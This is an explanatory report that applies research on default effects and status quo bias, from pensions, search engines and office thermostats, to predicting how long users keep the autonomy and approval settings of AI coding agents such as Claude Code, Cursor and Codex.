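# How Strongly Defaults Hold, and What That Predicts for AI Autonomy Settings

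## What a default is and what it means for an autonomy setting to stick

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions on a user's behalf, such as editing files, running commands, filling in web forms or sending messages. An autonomy setting controls what the agent may do without asking a person. The developer chooses the default, which is the setting already selected when the user gets the product. Some agents wait for the user's approval before each command, while others go ahead as a second model screens their actions and blocks those that look risky.

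If a developer ships an agent that asks before acting, or one that doesn't, how many users will still have that setting months later? The answer matters to the developer and to anyone who hopes to make agents safer through their default settings. Economists and psychologists have spent decades studying the same question in areas such as pension plans, organ donor registers and privacy menus. Their results make a prediction possible, if we distinguish a few terms.

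### Defaults and the status quo

A default is the option that applies if the user does nothing. In an opt-in design the user must act to join, and in an opt-out design the user must act to leave. An active choice has no default, because the user must pick an option before continuing. The same feature can be opt-in in one product and opt-out in another, as automatic screening of agents' actions is today.

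Status quo bias is a preference for the current option that the option's merits do not explain. Samuelson and Zeckhauser first showed it in experiments in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They started from the observation that almost every real decision includes the option of doing nothing or keeping one's last decision, which the textbook account of choice leaves out. They gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, and varied whether one of the options was presented as already in place.

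In the neutral version of one question, a student inherits a large sum of money from a great-uncle and must choose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, Treasury securities with a nearly certain return of 9%, and municipal bonds that pay 6% free of tax. In the other versions, the student inherits a portfolio with a significant part already invested in one of these four, and changing it costs almost nothing in tax and commission. In the neutral version, 9 of 28 students (32%) chose the municipal bonds, compared with 9 of 19 (47%) when the portfolio already held the bonds and 19 of 92 (21%) when it held one of the other investments.

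The bonds are the most striking of the four cases. For the other three investments the gap between being in place and not being in place was only 7 to 12 percentage points, and with groups this small none of those gaps passes a conventional test of significance. Pooling the answers to all the multiple-choice questions gives a steadier figure. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines to 66 options:

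- share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version
- share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

The two equations differ by 17 percentage points, whether or not the option is popular. One can read them as if 17% of the students took whatever was in place and the other 83% chose as they would have from a neutral list.

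The experiment differed from real software use in two ways that affect how far its results carry over. The choices were hypothetical and nobody was paid. Every student also had to tick a box, so staying took as much effort as leaving, whereas changing a setting three menus deep takes more effort than leaving it alone. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected real decisions to show more of the bias, since people grow used to what they have and may never notice that they have a choice. They also found that the bias was weaker when people had a stronger preference for an option, which will matter a good deal for agents. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans, found strong support for the bias in three of the four scenarios it repeated, including the investment question.

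A default is the option the maker preset, and the forecast here concerns defaults. A programmer who switched off all approval prompts last year and has not thought about it since is sticking with a status quo but not a default, because she chose the setting herself.

### Measuring the effect, and the three groups behind it

The size of a default's influence is a difference between two shares:

default effect = (share choosing an option when it is the default) − (share choosing it when the alternative is the default)

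Suppose users can choose between manual approval, where the agent asks them before actions such as running a command, and automatic review, where a model screens those actions instead. A share *a* of users will end up with manual approval whichever option is the default, and a share *r* will refuse it either way. The remaining share, *p* = 1 − *a* − *r*, are passive users, who end up with the default.

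Let *a* be the share of users who choose manual approval whatever the default, and *p* the share of passive users, who keep whichever default they are given. Then *a* + *p* of users have manual approval when it is the default, and *a* have it when automatic review is the default. The default effect is the difference, *p*.

In a hypothetical example, a company randomly assigns 200 new users to two groups of 100 and checks their settings after 90 days.

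| Default | In manual approval after 90 days | In automatic review after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval (100 users) | 55 | 45 |
| Automatic review (100 users) | 15 | 85 |

The default effect is 55 − 15 = 40 percentage points. Of every 100 users, about 15 want manual approval enough to switch to it, 45 want to switch away from it, and 40 keep whichever default they are given. A product manager who saw only the bottom row would report that 85% of users kept automatic review, and might conclude that they like it. But 40 of those 85 would have kept manual approval if that had been the default, so a retention rate measured under one default can't show how many users prefer the setting.

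The default effect also doesn't show what passive users would prefer if they had to choose. To learn that, the company needs a third group of users who must pick a setting without a default. If 25 of 100 users in that group pick manual approval, then roughly 10 of the 40 passive users lean toward manual approval and 30 toward the other setting.

The derivation assumes that nobody picks an option *because* it is not the default. If a share *d* of users does so, the measured difference is *p* − *d*, which understates the share of passive users. The example also has only two options, while real agents have more. A user who leaves manual approval may switch to automatic review or turn off checks altogether, and these choices have very different consequences for safety. Any figure for a default effect therefore has to be reported with the alternative it refers to.

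### Where agents start in late 2026

Coding agents now typically include some kind of permission system. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents and identified seven subsystems that each must handle in some way, including the one that decides "what runs, what asks, what is forbidden." The simplest version had only limits on cost and number of steps, while the most extensive, in OpenAI's Codex, combines policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox.

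A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, around the files and network addresses that a command can reach. It differs from the other controls in that it limits what an action can touch once it runs, while approval settings decide whether the action runs. An allow-rule is a saved permission that lets a class of actions, say every command that begins with "git status", run without a prompt. In bypass mode actions run with no ordinary approval step at all. Vendors have their own names for most of this:

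| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Manual | Allowlist, with the list left empty | Requests go to the user |
| Automatic review | Auto mode | Auto-review | Auto-review |
| Bypass mode | bypassPermissions | Run Everything | Full access |
| Default | Auto mode | Auto-review | Sandbox, with requests to the user |

Claude Code is the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. As late as March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the agent's default as "purposefully conservative": every file write and shell command required approval. That default changed for most individual and team plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), which checked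 this against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November, reports the same. The exceptions, which start in Manual, are organisations with a configuration for American health-privacy law, scripted runs with no person at the keyboard, and sessions on models that auto mode does not support.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made a similar change a little earlier. On 29 May 2026, it made Auto-review the recommended default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, this mode runs commands on the user's allowlist at once, runs other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. A week before the change, Cursor had closed its "Ask Every Time" mode to new users. Users can still get the old behaviour by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty, but they have to know that this works.

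Codex, by contrast, ran by default in a sandbox with the network turned off in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It could edit files and run commands freely inside the project folder, and it asked the user before going further. Automatic review was opt-in. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that turning it on has a model answer the same requests in place of the user, without permitting anything new. It was probably still opt-in in August, when Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, described a new command-line flag for turning it on. To bypass both the sandbox and the prompts, a user has to combine two settings, one for each, which OpenAI together calls full access.

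Similar names can refer to different autonomy settings. The "Auto" preset in Codex sends its approval requests to a person, whereas auto mode in Claude Code sends actions to a classifier. Ask-first settings also vary. Claude Code in Manual stops before most edits and commands, while Codex with its standard sandbox stops only at the sandbox boundary, so two users who have both "kept manual approval" may see very different numbers of prompts in a day.

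Defaults for browser and office agents are less settled. Cursor has a separate protection that stops its agent from operating a browser automatically, even in a mode that would otherwise allow it. By May, automatic review in Codex could cover a visit to a new website, but a request to operate another application on the user's computer still went to the user. For general office work, Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. For Microsoft's agent for managing cloud services, *Run modes* lists "Autonomous" as the default for incident plans and scheduled tasks, with "Review" as the alternative. In Snowflake's *Permission modes*, which covers an agent for data work, the ordinary mode is called Default Approvals and an automatic mode is still in preview. Payments are controlled more strictly. OpenAI's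 *Notes de version* (2026) describes a wallet, introduced in November, that lets an agent shop, but the user must review each purchase and authorise it with a face or fingerprint scan.

### What counts as sticking

Setting retention is the share of users whose setting is still the default after a stated time. It is the easiest quantity to measure, since the software can read the setting, but it can be very misleading. For example, a user might leave Claude Code in Manual but save an allow-rule for every command that starts with "python". The agent can then write nearly anything as a Python script and run it without asking for her approval. She still counts as retained because her setting is still Manual, which is also what the status bar shows.

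Behaviour retention is the share of users who still do what the setting was meant to bring about. For manual approval, that means reading a request before approving it. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. Anthropic is arguing for its new default, and it grants that most prompts probably concern safe commands, which a careful reader would approve too. The 97% therefore does not measure behaviour retention, but it is a reason not to assume that users who keep manual approval on still read the requests.

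The outcome, meaning whether fewer databases are lost, fewer secrets leak, or more work gets done, is separate from both. If users cannot tell a dangerous command from a harmless one, the outcome may not change much even if the setting stays in place and they read every prompt.

A changed setting doesn't reliably show what a user decided either. In Claude Code, one of the options for approving a plan also switches the session into auto mode. On Cursor's forum, one user complained in *Run mode not respected* that an approval prompt included a pre-ticked box for Auto-review, and that accepting the command replaced his saved Allowlist setting. This is a single report, but a count of settings would record a switch that the user says he never chose.

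A prediction must also specify which users and what period it covers. People who have already saved a preference differ from newcomers because Anthropic left saved settings in place when it changed the default, and showed some users a single question about switching. Anthropic's figure that 25% of interactive sessions begin in bypass mode does not mean that 25% of users start in it, because a heavy user starts many sessions. The period matters because behavior can change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Accurate forecasts for the first week and the sixth month could therefore differ greatly.

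"Still on the default" becomes ambiguous when the maker changes the default. Someone who installed Claude Code in the spring and never touched the setting started in Manual and now starts in auto mode. She is on the current default but no longer on her original one, even though she changed nothing. "Most users keep the default" is therefore too vague to test. Data could refute a more specific claim, such as "Of individual subscribers who first install the agent in January, 80% will still start their sessions in automatic review 90 days later" (the 80% figure is invented).

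To reach a number of that kind, this report first compares the effort of changing a setting once with the effort of living with it every day. It then draws a starting estimate from pooled studies of defaults and the record of pension enrolment. Predicting that users will keep a setting doesn't predict the outcome, so the report next checks whether keeping it changes what happens. It then adjusts the estimate, mainly for whether the setting is silent or keeps interrupting users, but also for what users know and for administrators who choose on their behalf. Finally, it compares the estimate with what users of coding agents have actually done, tests it against the 2026 change of defaults, and sets out what the evidence supports and what remains open.

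## Weighing the cost of changing a setting against the cost of keeping it

Changing a disliked default has a one-time switching cost, which is the time, effort and worry of making the change. Leaving it in place has a daily keeping cost, such as minutes lost to prompts or the discomfort of an office that is too cold. If a default wastes ten minutes a day, an hour spent changing it is recovered within a week. People put up with defaults that are much worse than this relative to the effort of changing them, sometimes for years, so a forecast can't assume that they simply compare the two totals.

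### Why people stay where they are

Economists broadly agree on the possible causes of default effects. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) list opt-out costs, procrastination, inattention and psychological anchoring as possible causes in American workplace pensions. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) also consider loss aversion and the possibility that people may read the default as a recommendation.

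Changing a setting takes the mechanical effort of finding the menu and clicking, and the mental effort of working out which option would be better. The mental effort can be far larger. Someone can change a pension contribution with one phone call and still need an evening to settle on the number. A company can reduce the mechanical effort by redesigning a menu, but people still have to work out which option is right for them.

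Inattention is different because the person is not weighing anything. Someone who has forgotten a setting, or never knew about it, will not change it, however large the gain, until something draws their attention to it, such as a payslip that looks wrong.

A procrastinator knows about the choice and intends to change, but puts it off. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes a 2001 survey of employees at a large American company, in which 68% felt they were saving too little, 24% planned to start saving more in the near future, and 3% followed through.

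People may also keep a default because they take it as advice. An employer or software maker presumably knows more about the options than a newcomer does, so deferring to its choice can be sensible, at least if its interests match the newcomer's.

Finally, people can come to measure gains and losses from the default, and most people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A user who switches from manual approval to automatic review loses some control and gains some time, and the reverse is true for a user who switches the other way. Both users can therefore see the switch as a net loss and prefer to keep their current setting.

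The 17-point gap in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire gives a rough idea of how large an effect these last two causes can have without the others. Clicking effort, delay and forgetting could not have contributed to the gap, so it must have come from advice, the reference point, or students avoiding the effort of thinking.

### A rule for when a user switches

Procrastination can be described with a formula. Let *k* be the switching cost and *b* the daily gain from switching, which is the keeping cost of the present setting minus that of the alternative. Let β be the weight a user gives to everything after today. A user with β = 1 minds an hour of tedious work tomorrow as much as an hour today, while a user with β = 0.7 minds it only as much as 42 minutes today. Economists call a β below 1 present bias. Ordinary discounting makes almost no difference from one day to the next, so we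 can leave it out here.

Suppose the user believes that if she doesn't make the change today, she will make it tomorrow. Her two options look like this from where she stands:

- change today: −*k* + *b* + β × (*b* on every later day)
- change tomorrow: β × (−*k* + *b* on every later day)

The gains on later days are the same in both lines and cancel out. Changing today is better only if −*k* + *b* is greater than −β*k*, which rearranges to:

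*b* > (1 − β)*k*

The right-hand side is the relief she gets from putting off the chore by one day. She acts today only if she values a day's gain more than that relief.

If β = 0.7, a user will spend 60 minutes changing a setting today only if the change saves her more than 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes a day. If it saves 10 minutes a day, she puts it off, and she does the same every day after that. After a year she has lost 3,650 minutes, about 61 hours, to avoid an hour's work, although she never decided to keep the setting. With β = 1, the threshold would be zero and she would switch on the first day. She would also switch on the first day if the change took one minute, because the threshold would then be 18 seconds a day.

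She delays largely because she believes she will act tomorrow. If she realised that skipping today meant skipping three days, she would weigh the 18 minutes of relief against 10 + 7 + 7 = 24 minutes of lost time and switch today. A deadline has a similar effect. When tonight is the last chance, she compares switching with never switching, and she switches because a year of gains far outweighs an hour of work.

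Blumenstock and colleagues use a slightly different version, based on work by O'Donoghue and Rabin. In a savings plan, the reward always comes later than the effort, so the user discounts even the first day's gain and the threshold rises to (1 − β)*k*/β, or about 26 minutes in the example. The simpler version fits most software settings better because their benefit starts on the day of the change.

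This arithmetic applies only once the user notices that there is a choice. The rule also divides people too sharply into those who switch as soon as they notice and those who never do. In any real group, *k*, *b* and β differ from person to person, and *k* also varies for the same person depending on how busy they are. The rule is therefore better for predicting which of two defaults will hold longer than for predicting what share of people will stay with a default.

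### Separating the causes on an Afghan payroll

In most data the causes are tangled together. Blumenstock and colleagues pulled several of them apart with a new savings account at Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. They randomly assigned 949 employees a default contribution of either 0% or 5% of salary. Separately, they drew lots for the employer's match, which added nothing, 25% or 50% to whatever the employee saved over six months. Anyone could move to any rate between 0% and 10%. After two months, these shares were contributing something:

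| Employer's match | Default 0% | Default 5% | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 points |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 44 points |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 29 points |

Across all the plans, the default effect was 40 percentage points, which Blumenstock and colleagues estimate is about as large as the effect of a 50% match. The default determined fewer people's choices when the match made saving clearly the better deal, as one would expect if strong preferences make people less likely to stay with the status quo. Even with a 50% match, though, 43% of the people whose default contribution was zero still saved nothing.

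Employees taking the default as advice can't explain much of its effect. They all knew that a lottery had picked it, and only 6 of 472 actively moved to the 5% rate, which they might have done if they saw that rate as their employer's recommendation. Blumenstock and colleagues don't claim that advice is unimportant elsewhere. Defaults in ordinary software aren't set by lottery, and users may well assume that the maker chose them for a reason.

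Making the change also took little effort. To change their rate, employees only had to tell the personnel department in person or by phone, email or text message. In a survey, 87% said they fully understood the account, but only a little over 70% knew they could change their rate by calling the department, so some people may not have changed it because they didn't know how.

The researchers tested the roles of inattention and mental effort by trying to prompt people to change their rate. The table counts those who did so on the day of each event or the day after.

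| Event | Employees | Changed their rate |
|---|---|---|
| First payday | 943 | 22 (2.3%) |
| Later paydays | 936 | 2 (0.2%) |
| Phone survey about their finances | 441 | 3 (0.7%) |
| Text message with their current rate and the number to call | 224 | 6 (2.7%) |
| Offer of a financial consultation | 469 | 54 (11.5%) |

In the consultation, someone from personnel called the employee, explained the account, offered to calculate the savings at different rates, and could change the rate during the call. Of the 54 who switched, 47 had asked for the calculation. Because they chose to ask, they may already have been readier to change, and the call also spared them the clicking. But the text message had given people a phone number and achieved very little, which suggests that forgetting was not the main obstacle.

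Blumenstock and colleagues also measured β directly, by having employees choose between real payments at different dates. About 41% of the employees had a β below 1. Employees at the ninetieth percentile of β were 9 percentage points less likely to still be on the default than those at the tenth percentile, where β was 0.67. The user in the example above, whose β was 0.7, would therefore have been one of the more impatient people at Roshan.

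They conclude that the default effect comes largely from present bias together with the mental effort of comparing savings plans. That seems right in direction but stronger than the data support. β alone accounted for about 1% of the variation in who stayed. In a further test, 73% accepted the consultation when it was offered at once, and 79% when it was offered for a week later. Present-biased employees accounted for most of the gap, as the theory predicts, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added a full set of controls. Even with the consultation, by far the most effective of their measures, most people stayed where they were. One employee's account does match the theory very well. He had meant to change his rate throughout the six months but never found the time to work out how it would affect his budget.

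Loss aversion looks like a less likely explanation, though the experiment doesn't rule it out. Employees with a default 5% deduction and no match took home less pay than before. If their old pay was their reference point, they should have stopped the deduction quickly, but 36% stayed at exactly 5%. Blumenstock and colleagues concede that people might use both their pay and their savings as reference points, in which case any change to the deduction would feel like a loss.

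The match ended after six months, and everyone then had to choose whether to keep saving. Half of those who had started on the 5% default chose to continue, compared with 40% of those who had started at zero. Some passive users had apparently come to want the savings the default gave them.

### How much of it is inattention

Attention mattered little at Roshan, where monthly messages told everyone how much they were saving. It seems to matter more for a setting that works in the background. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) studied one such setting, the default search engine, in a 2024 experiment with American desktop users. A browser extension recorded their searches, and 1,461 people kept it installed for the full two months. Nearly all of them used Google at the start.

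The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and then walked them through the setting. Only 1.2% of the Google users picked Microsoft's Bing. The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. They got no reminders after that. Going back to Google meant reversing a change they had just made with step-by-step help. Yet among those who took the offer, Bing's share of searches was still 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

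Among those still on Bing who answered an exit survey, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found switching too much trouble. A third group helps separate preference from inertia. These users agreed to use Bing for two weeks for pay and then had to choose a search engine. Among those who met the conditions for payment, Bing's share at the end of the study was 35%. Its share was 11 points higher among the earlier users, who were not asked to choose afterward, even though they had agreed to only two days.

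Allcott and colleagues fitted a model in which some users never think about the setting and the rest think of it now and then. They estimate that 34% never do (with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 41%), and that each of the others has an 82% chance of considering the choice in any two weeks, though that could be anywhere between 38% and 97%. If φ is the share who never notice and π the chance that the others notice in a given period, then among users who would want to leave a default

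share still on it after *n* periods = φ + (1 − φ)(1 − π)ⁿ

With the central estimates, 46% would still be there after two weeks, 36% after four weeks, and 34% for good.

The estimated switching cost, by contrast, is only 0.4 cents per two weeks of use. That figure spreads a one-off cost of about $2 over all the time that follows, assuming an interest rate of 5% a year.

A switching cost of $2 is small, but it might still deter a procrastinator, and the model doesn't account for procrastination. With β = 0.7, a user facing that cost needs a gain of more than 60 cents a day before she acts. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the median user of Google's Chrome browser would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, which is 23 cents a day. A user with β = 0.7 who stood to gain that much from switching could notice the wrong search engine every morning and still put off changing it, and the model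 would count her as inattentive. The 34% is therefore better read as the share of users kept from switching by inattention, procrastination or both. It also comes from people who take online surveys for money and had just learned where the setting was, so other users might well find switching harder.

The two experiments differ in when people left their initial setting, which may help to tell the causes apart. At Roshan, 35% of employees changed their rate in the enrolment period of just over two weeks, 41% had done so by the end of February, and then almost nobody else did until the consultations began. The search users gradually returned to Google over two months. Procrastinators who weigh the same trade-off every day make the same choice every day, so the share who keep the setting stays flat. If people instead notice a setting at random moments, that share falls gradually toward a floor.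 A company with weekly retention figures could look for either pattern.

### Putting a price on switching

Pension economists have tried to express the switching cost in dollars. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used records from over 100 American retirement plans and a British survey panel. In Britain, automatic enrolment raises saving strongly at first but much less after three years. A model of lifetime saving could reproduce this pattern with a switching cost of about $250. According to *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), workers in the model pay this cost when they join the plan, leave it or change their contribution rate.

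Earlier studies had put the cost of changing the setting at thousands of dollars. Choukhmane attributes the difference to how much workers lose by waiting. Someone who doesn't contribute this year can contribute more in later years, so staying out for a while costs less than it seems to. Vesting also reduces the loss. As Choi and colleagues explain, employees in the model's main case earn full rights to the employer's match only over two years, and many new hires leave sooner, so they have little reason to hurry. In the terms used above, the earlier studies set *b* too high, so they needed a very large *k* to explain why people stayed.

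Present bias can inflate such an estimate in the same way. Suppose an economist watches the user with the one-hour chore lose ten minutes a day for a year. If she assumes no present bias (β = 1), she will infer a switching cost of at least 61 hours, because the user would otherwise have switched, when the true cost is one hour. The $250 is likewise the value that makes one model fit, and it will include the effect of any forgetting or procrastination the model leaves out, so it shouldn't be taken as the price of filling in a form.

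Even with that caution, the estimates of *k* are far apart, at $250 for a pension and perhaps $2 for a search engine. The gap makes sense because a pension decision involves tax, guesses about the future and a number the worker has to work out, while going back to a familiar search engine requires no thought. An estimate of *k* from one kind of setting is a poor guide to *k* in another unless the two decisions take about equally hard thought.

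### When the keeping cost is easy to feel

Office heating is a good test of the rule because people notice when a room is cold and can turn a dial in seconds. With inattention mostly ruled out and *k* very small, the rule predicts that people will keep the default only while their discomfort is slight.

In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) lowered the default temperature in an OECD office building and tracked the occupants' settings for six weeks in winter. On average, each 1°C reduction in the default lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C. They attribute 65% of this drop to the occupants' behaviour, a result that is only just statistically significant.

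Brown and colleagues found that lowering the default by one degree reduced the chosen temperature more than lowering it by two. The rule could explain this. The daily gain from turning the dial grows with the cold, so a bigger cut pushes more people past their threshold, and people who turn the dial go all the way back to the temperature they like. If everyone who overrode the default returned to their old setting, the average fall would equal the size of the cut times the share of people who left it alone. A two-degree cut would then lower the average less than a one-degree cut only if fewer than half as many people left it alone.

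People who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment were also less affected by it. They were used to adjusting the dial, so *k* was lower for them from the start.

The calculation changes if the setting keeps going back to the default. *Nudgeable, to a degree*, a study of university residence halls, found that temperature defaults held mainly because changing them again and again took effort, and because residents were concerned for other people's comfort and confused about how the thermostats worked. Some residents kept the default because they didn't believe they could change it. When a change lasts only a day, today's effort brings only today's gain, so a user acts only if *b* is greater than *k*. For the one-hour chore, the threshold rises from 18 minutes a day to 60, and present bias no longer affects it. A default is therefore considerably harder to escape if overrides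 expire, for example at the end of each session, than if the user can change it permanently.

When Britain's minimum default pension contribution rose from 2% of income to 5% and then 8%, opt-outs didn't increase significantly. But as Choi and colleagues point out, leaving also became more expensive, because the employer's contribution that a worker would forgo rose from 1% to 2% to 3%. The default took more of workers' pay, but the gain from leaving may not have grown much, so the case may not contradict the idea that more people leave a default when it costs them more. A forecaster has to compare the default with the alternative, not just look at the size of the default.

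### When a company wants its users to leave

So far we have treated *k* and *b* as properties of the setting, but a company that dislikes a default can change both, as American banks did with overdraft fees. When a customer's account is empty, the bank can cover a card payment and charge a fee for doing so. Since 2010, federal rules have let banks charge this fee on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments only if the customer has agreed in advance. The default is no cover and no fee, which protects customers and costs banks money.

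Effort normally helps a default to hold, but here the banks used it to push people away from the default. In a Credit Slips blog post, *When Nudges Fail* (2013), law professor Lauren Willis explained that they made staying with the default more burdensome than leaving it. Suppose a bank asks customers at every login whether they want overdraft cover, and stops asking only if they say yes. The question makes customers notice the choice, the one-click answer brings *k* close to zero, and the repetition adds a daily keeping cost that the default didn't have before. This removes everything that usually holds people in place, and the rule correctly predicts that many will leave.

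A regulator could not have used the rule to predict that banks would do this. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, concludes that a protective default is unlikely to work where firms have the motive and the means to move people out of it, unless substantive regulation backs it up. A forecast for any default therefore has to account for what its provider stands to gain.

Willis warns that the people who opt out of a default may be those who would benefit most from keeping it. A bank earns the most in fees from customers who often run out of money, so it has every reason to aim its opt-out offers at them. Even if 80% of users kept a default, the 20% who left could include nearly everyone it was meant to protect.

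These customers may also misjudge the gain from leaving, so the rule has to use the gain a user expects. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue in *Rethinking Nudge* that ignorance can therefore strengthen or weaken a default. A form that is hard to fill in makes a default stickier, but a choice that is hard to understand may make it less sticky, because people opt out without learning what they are giving up. The effort of thinking keeps people on a default only if they feel they must think before switching, and a well-placed button can remove that feeling. The Cursor user who complained that a pre-ticked box had replaced his Allowlist setting described a small case of this, though nothing in his report shows that Cursor intended it.

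## Choosing a starting estimate from pooled studies and pension enrolment

The switching rule can't give the share of people who will stay with a default, so a forecaster needs evidence of how often people have kept other defaults. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into a single estimate, provide the broadest evidence. The longest record comes from American workplace pensions, where economists have followed employees for up to five years after they joined a company.

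### What 58 comparisons of defaults found

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 results covering 73,675 people, 41,952 of them from a single study. It included only studies that compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version, the comparison that defines a default effect.

Some of these studies counted how many people said yes, while others measured an amount, such as the size of a donation. To combine them, Jachimowicz and colleagues converted each result to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The average was *d* = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. It fell to 0.63 when they accounted for some results coming from the same study or article.

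For a yes-or-no choice, *d* can be turned back into percentages. If *p*₁ is the share choosing an option when it is the default and *p*₂ the share choosing it when the alternative is the default, then, with angles in radians,

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The same *d* therefore means a different number of percentage points depending on how popular the option already is. With *d* = 0.68:

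| Share when the alternative is the default | Share when the option is the default | Default effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 28 points |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| 80% | 98% | 18 points |

Across the 38 results from yes-or-no choices, the default effect averaged 27 points, compared with 17 in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire and 40 on the Afghan payroll.

The 58 results varied widely. Of these, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, 10 showed no significant effect, and 2 showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites a reversal outside the laboratory, in which 75% of parents agreed to have their sons vaccinated against the human papillomavirus under an opt-in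 design and 52% under an opt-out one.

The interval of 0.53 to 0.83 therefore measures how precisely we know the average over many settings, and the effect in the next setting could fall far outside it. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.077. With 58 results of nearly equal weight, the standard deviation between settings is then roughly 0.077 × √58, or 0.58. If effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of settings have a *d* between 0.10 and 1.26. For a choice on which people would otherwise split evenly, that range corresponds to a default effect of 5 to 59 percentage points.

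### Which features made a default stronger

Knowing more about a setting narrows this range less than one would hope. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects for purchases of products or services and smaller ones for environmental choices, though the environmental result was only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. *The Nudging Effect of Default Options* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a separate meta-analysis, likewise found larger effects for decisions about money than for those about health or the environment, and larger effects in Western countries than in Eastern ones.

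In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, Jachimowicz and his co-authors suggest that people care less about their search engine than about the environment, for example, and so accept the default more often when choosing a search engine. They also suggest that defaults are weaker when a population is divided, but the strength of people's preferences seems to matter more. If everyone firmly wants the same option, they will choose it whatever the default is, so the default has no effect. The same is true when two equal camps firmly disagree.

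Two trained raters also scored each study on whether its default looked like a recommendation, whether it felt like the status quo, and whether it was easier to keep than to change. Looking like a recommendation added 0.32 to *d* for each step on a scale from 0 to 2, and feeling like the status quo added 0.31. Ease made no measurable difference, but few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to leave the default, and the raters worked from descriptions of the designs. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that the effort of switching keeps people on a default, and a poor reason to ignore how many menus a user must go through to change a setting.

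The effect also did not clearly differ between field and laboratory studies, between online and paper choices, or between studies with and without real money at stake. This is mildly reassuring for anyone applying the average to software. But even with all these features in the model, real differences between studies accounted for 92% of the remaining variation.

### Publication bias and the wider argument about nudges

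Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that found an effect than one that didn't, so an average of published results can be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this by looking for gaps in the pattern of results. Their test suggested that eight studies were missing, but these had larger effects, and filling the gaps raised the average to 0.80. They warn that a related test is unreliable when results vary this much, so this is weak evidence that publication bias hasn't inflated the average.

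Researchers disagree much more sharply about nudges in general. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. Defaults are one kind, and others include reminders, labels and comparisons with neighbours. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average *d* of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data using many models of how publication might have distorted the results, with most weight on the models that best predicted the data. The average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disputed Mertens and colleagues' interpretation and reported a corrected average of about zero.

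Maier and colleagues group defaults with other changes to how options are arranged, which they call "structure" interventions. For this group, the correction was less severe and the result less certain. The average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12 using all the results, and to 0.23 using only the most precise result from each study. The evidence was almost evenly balanced between an effect and no effect in the first analysis, and favoured an effect by about three to one in the second. For an evenly split choice, those averages correspond to roughly 6 and 11 percentage points. Their intervals run from zero to almost 0.5, so the effect could be negligible or substantial.

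The blog Data Colada objected that both the original average and the corrected one are meaningless because they combine unlike studies. In their *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and his co-authors accepted that this variation between studies is an important issue. They had already noted in their original article that some nudges might work even if the average is zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) goes further and questions whether the average effect is near zero at all. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. The correction models assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies many negative results that nobody published. But the published data would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a great deal, and hardly any backfired. Replication Index prefers to average only the positive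 results, which gives a *d* of 0.37 after correction, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60.

The criticism of the symmetry assumption is convincing, but the alternative average is little use for prediction because nobody knows in advance which nudges will work. The direction of the effect is less uncertain for defaults, since only 2 of the 58 results were significantly negative.

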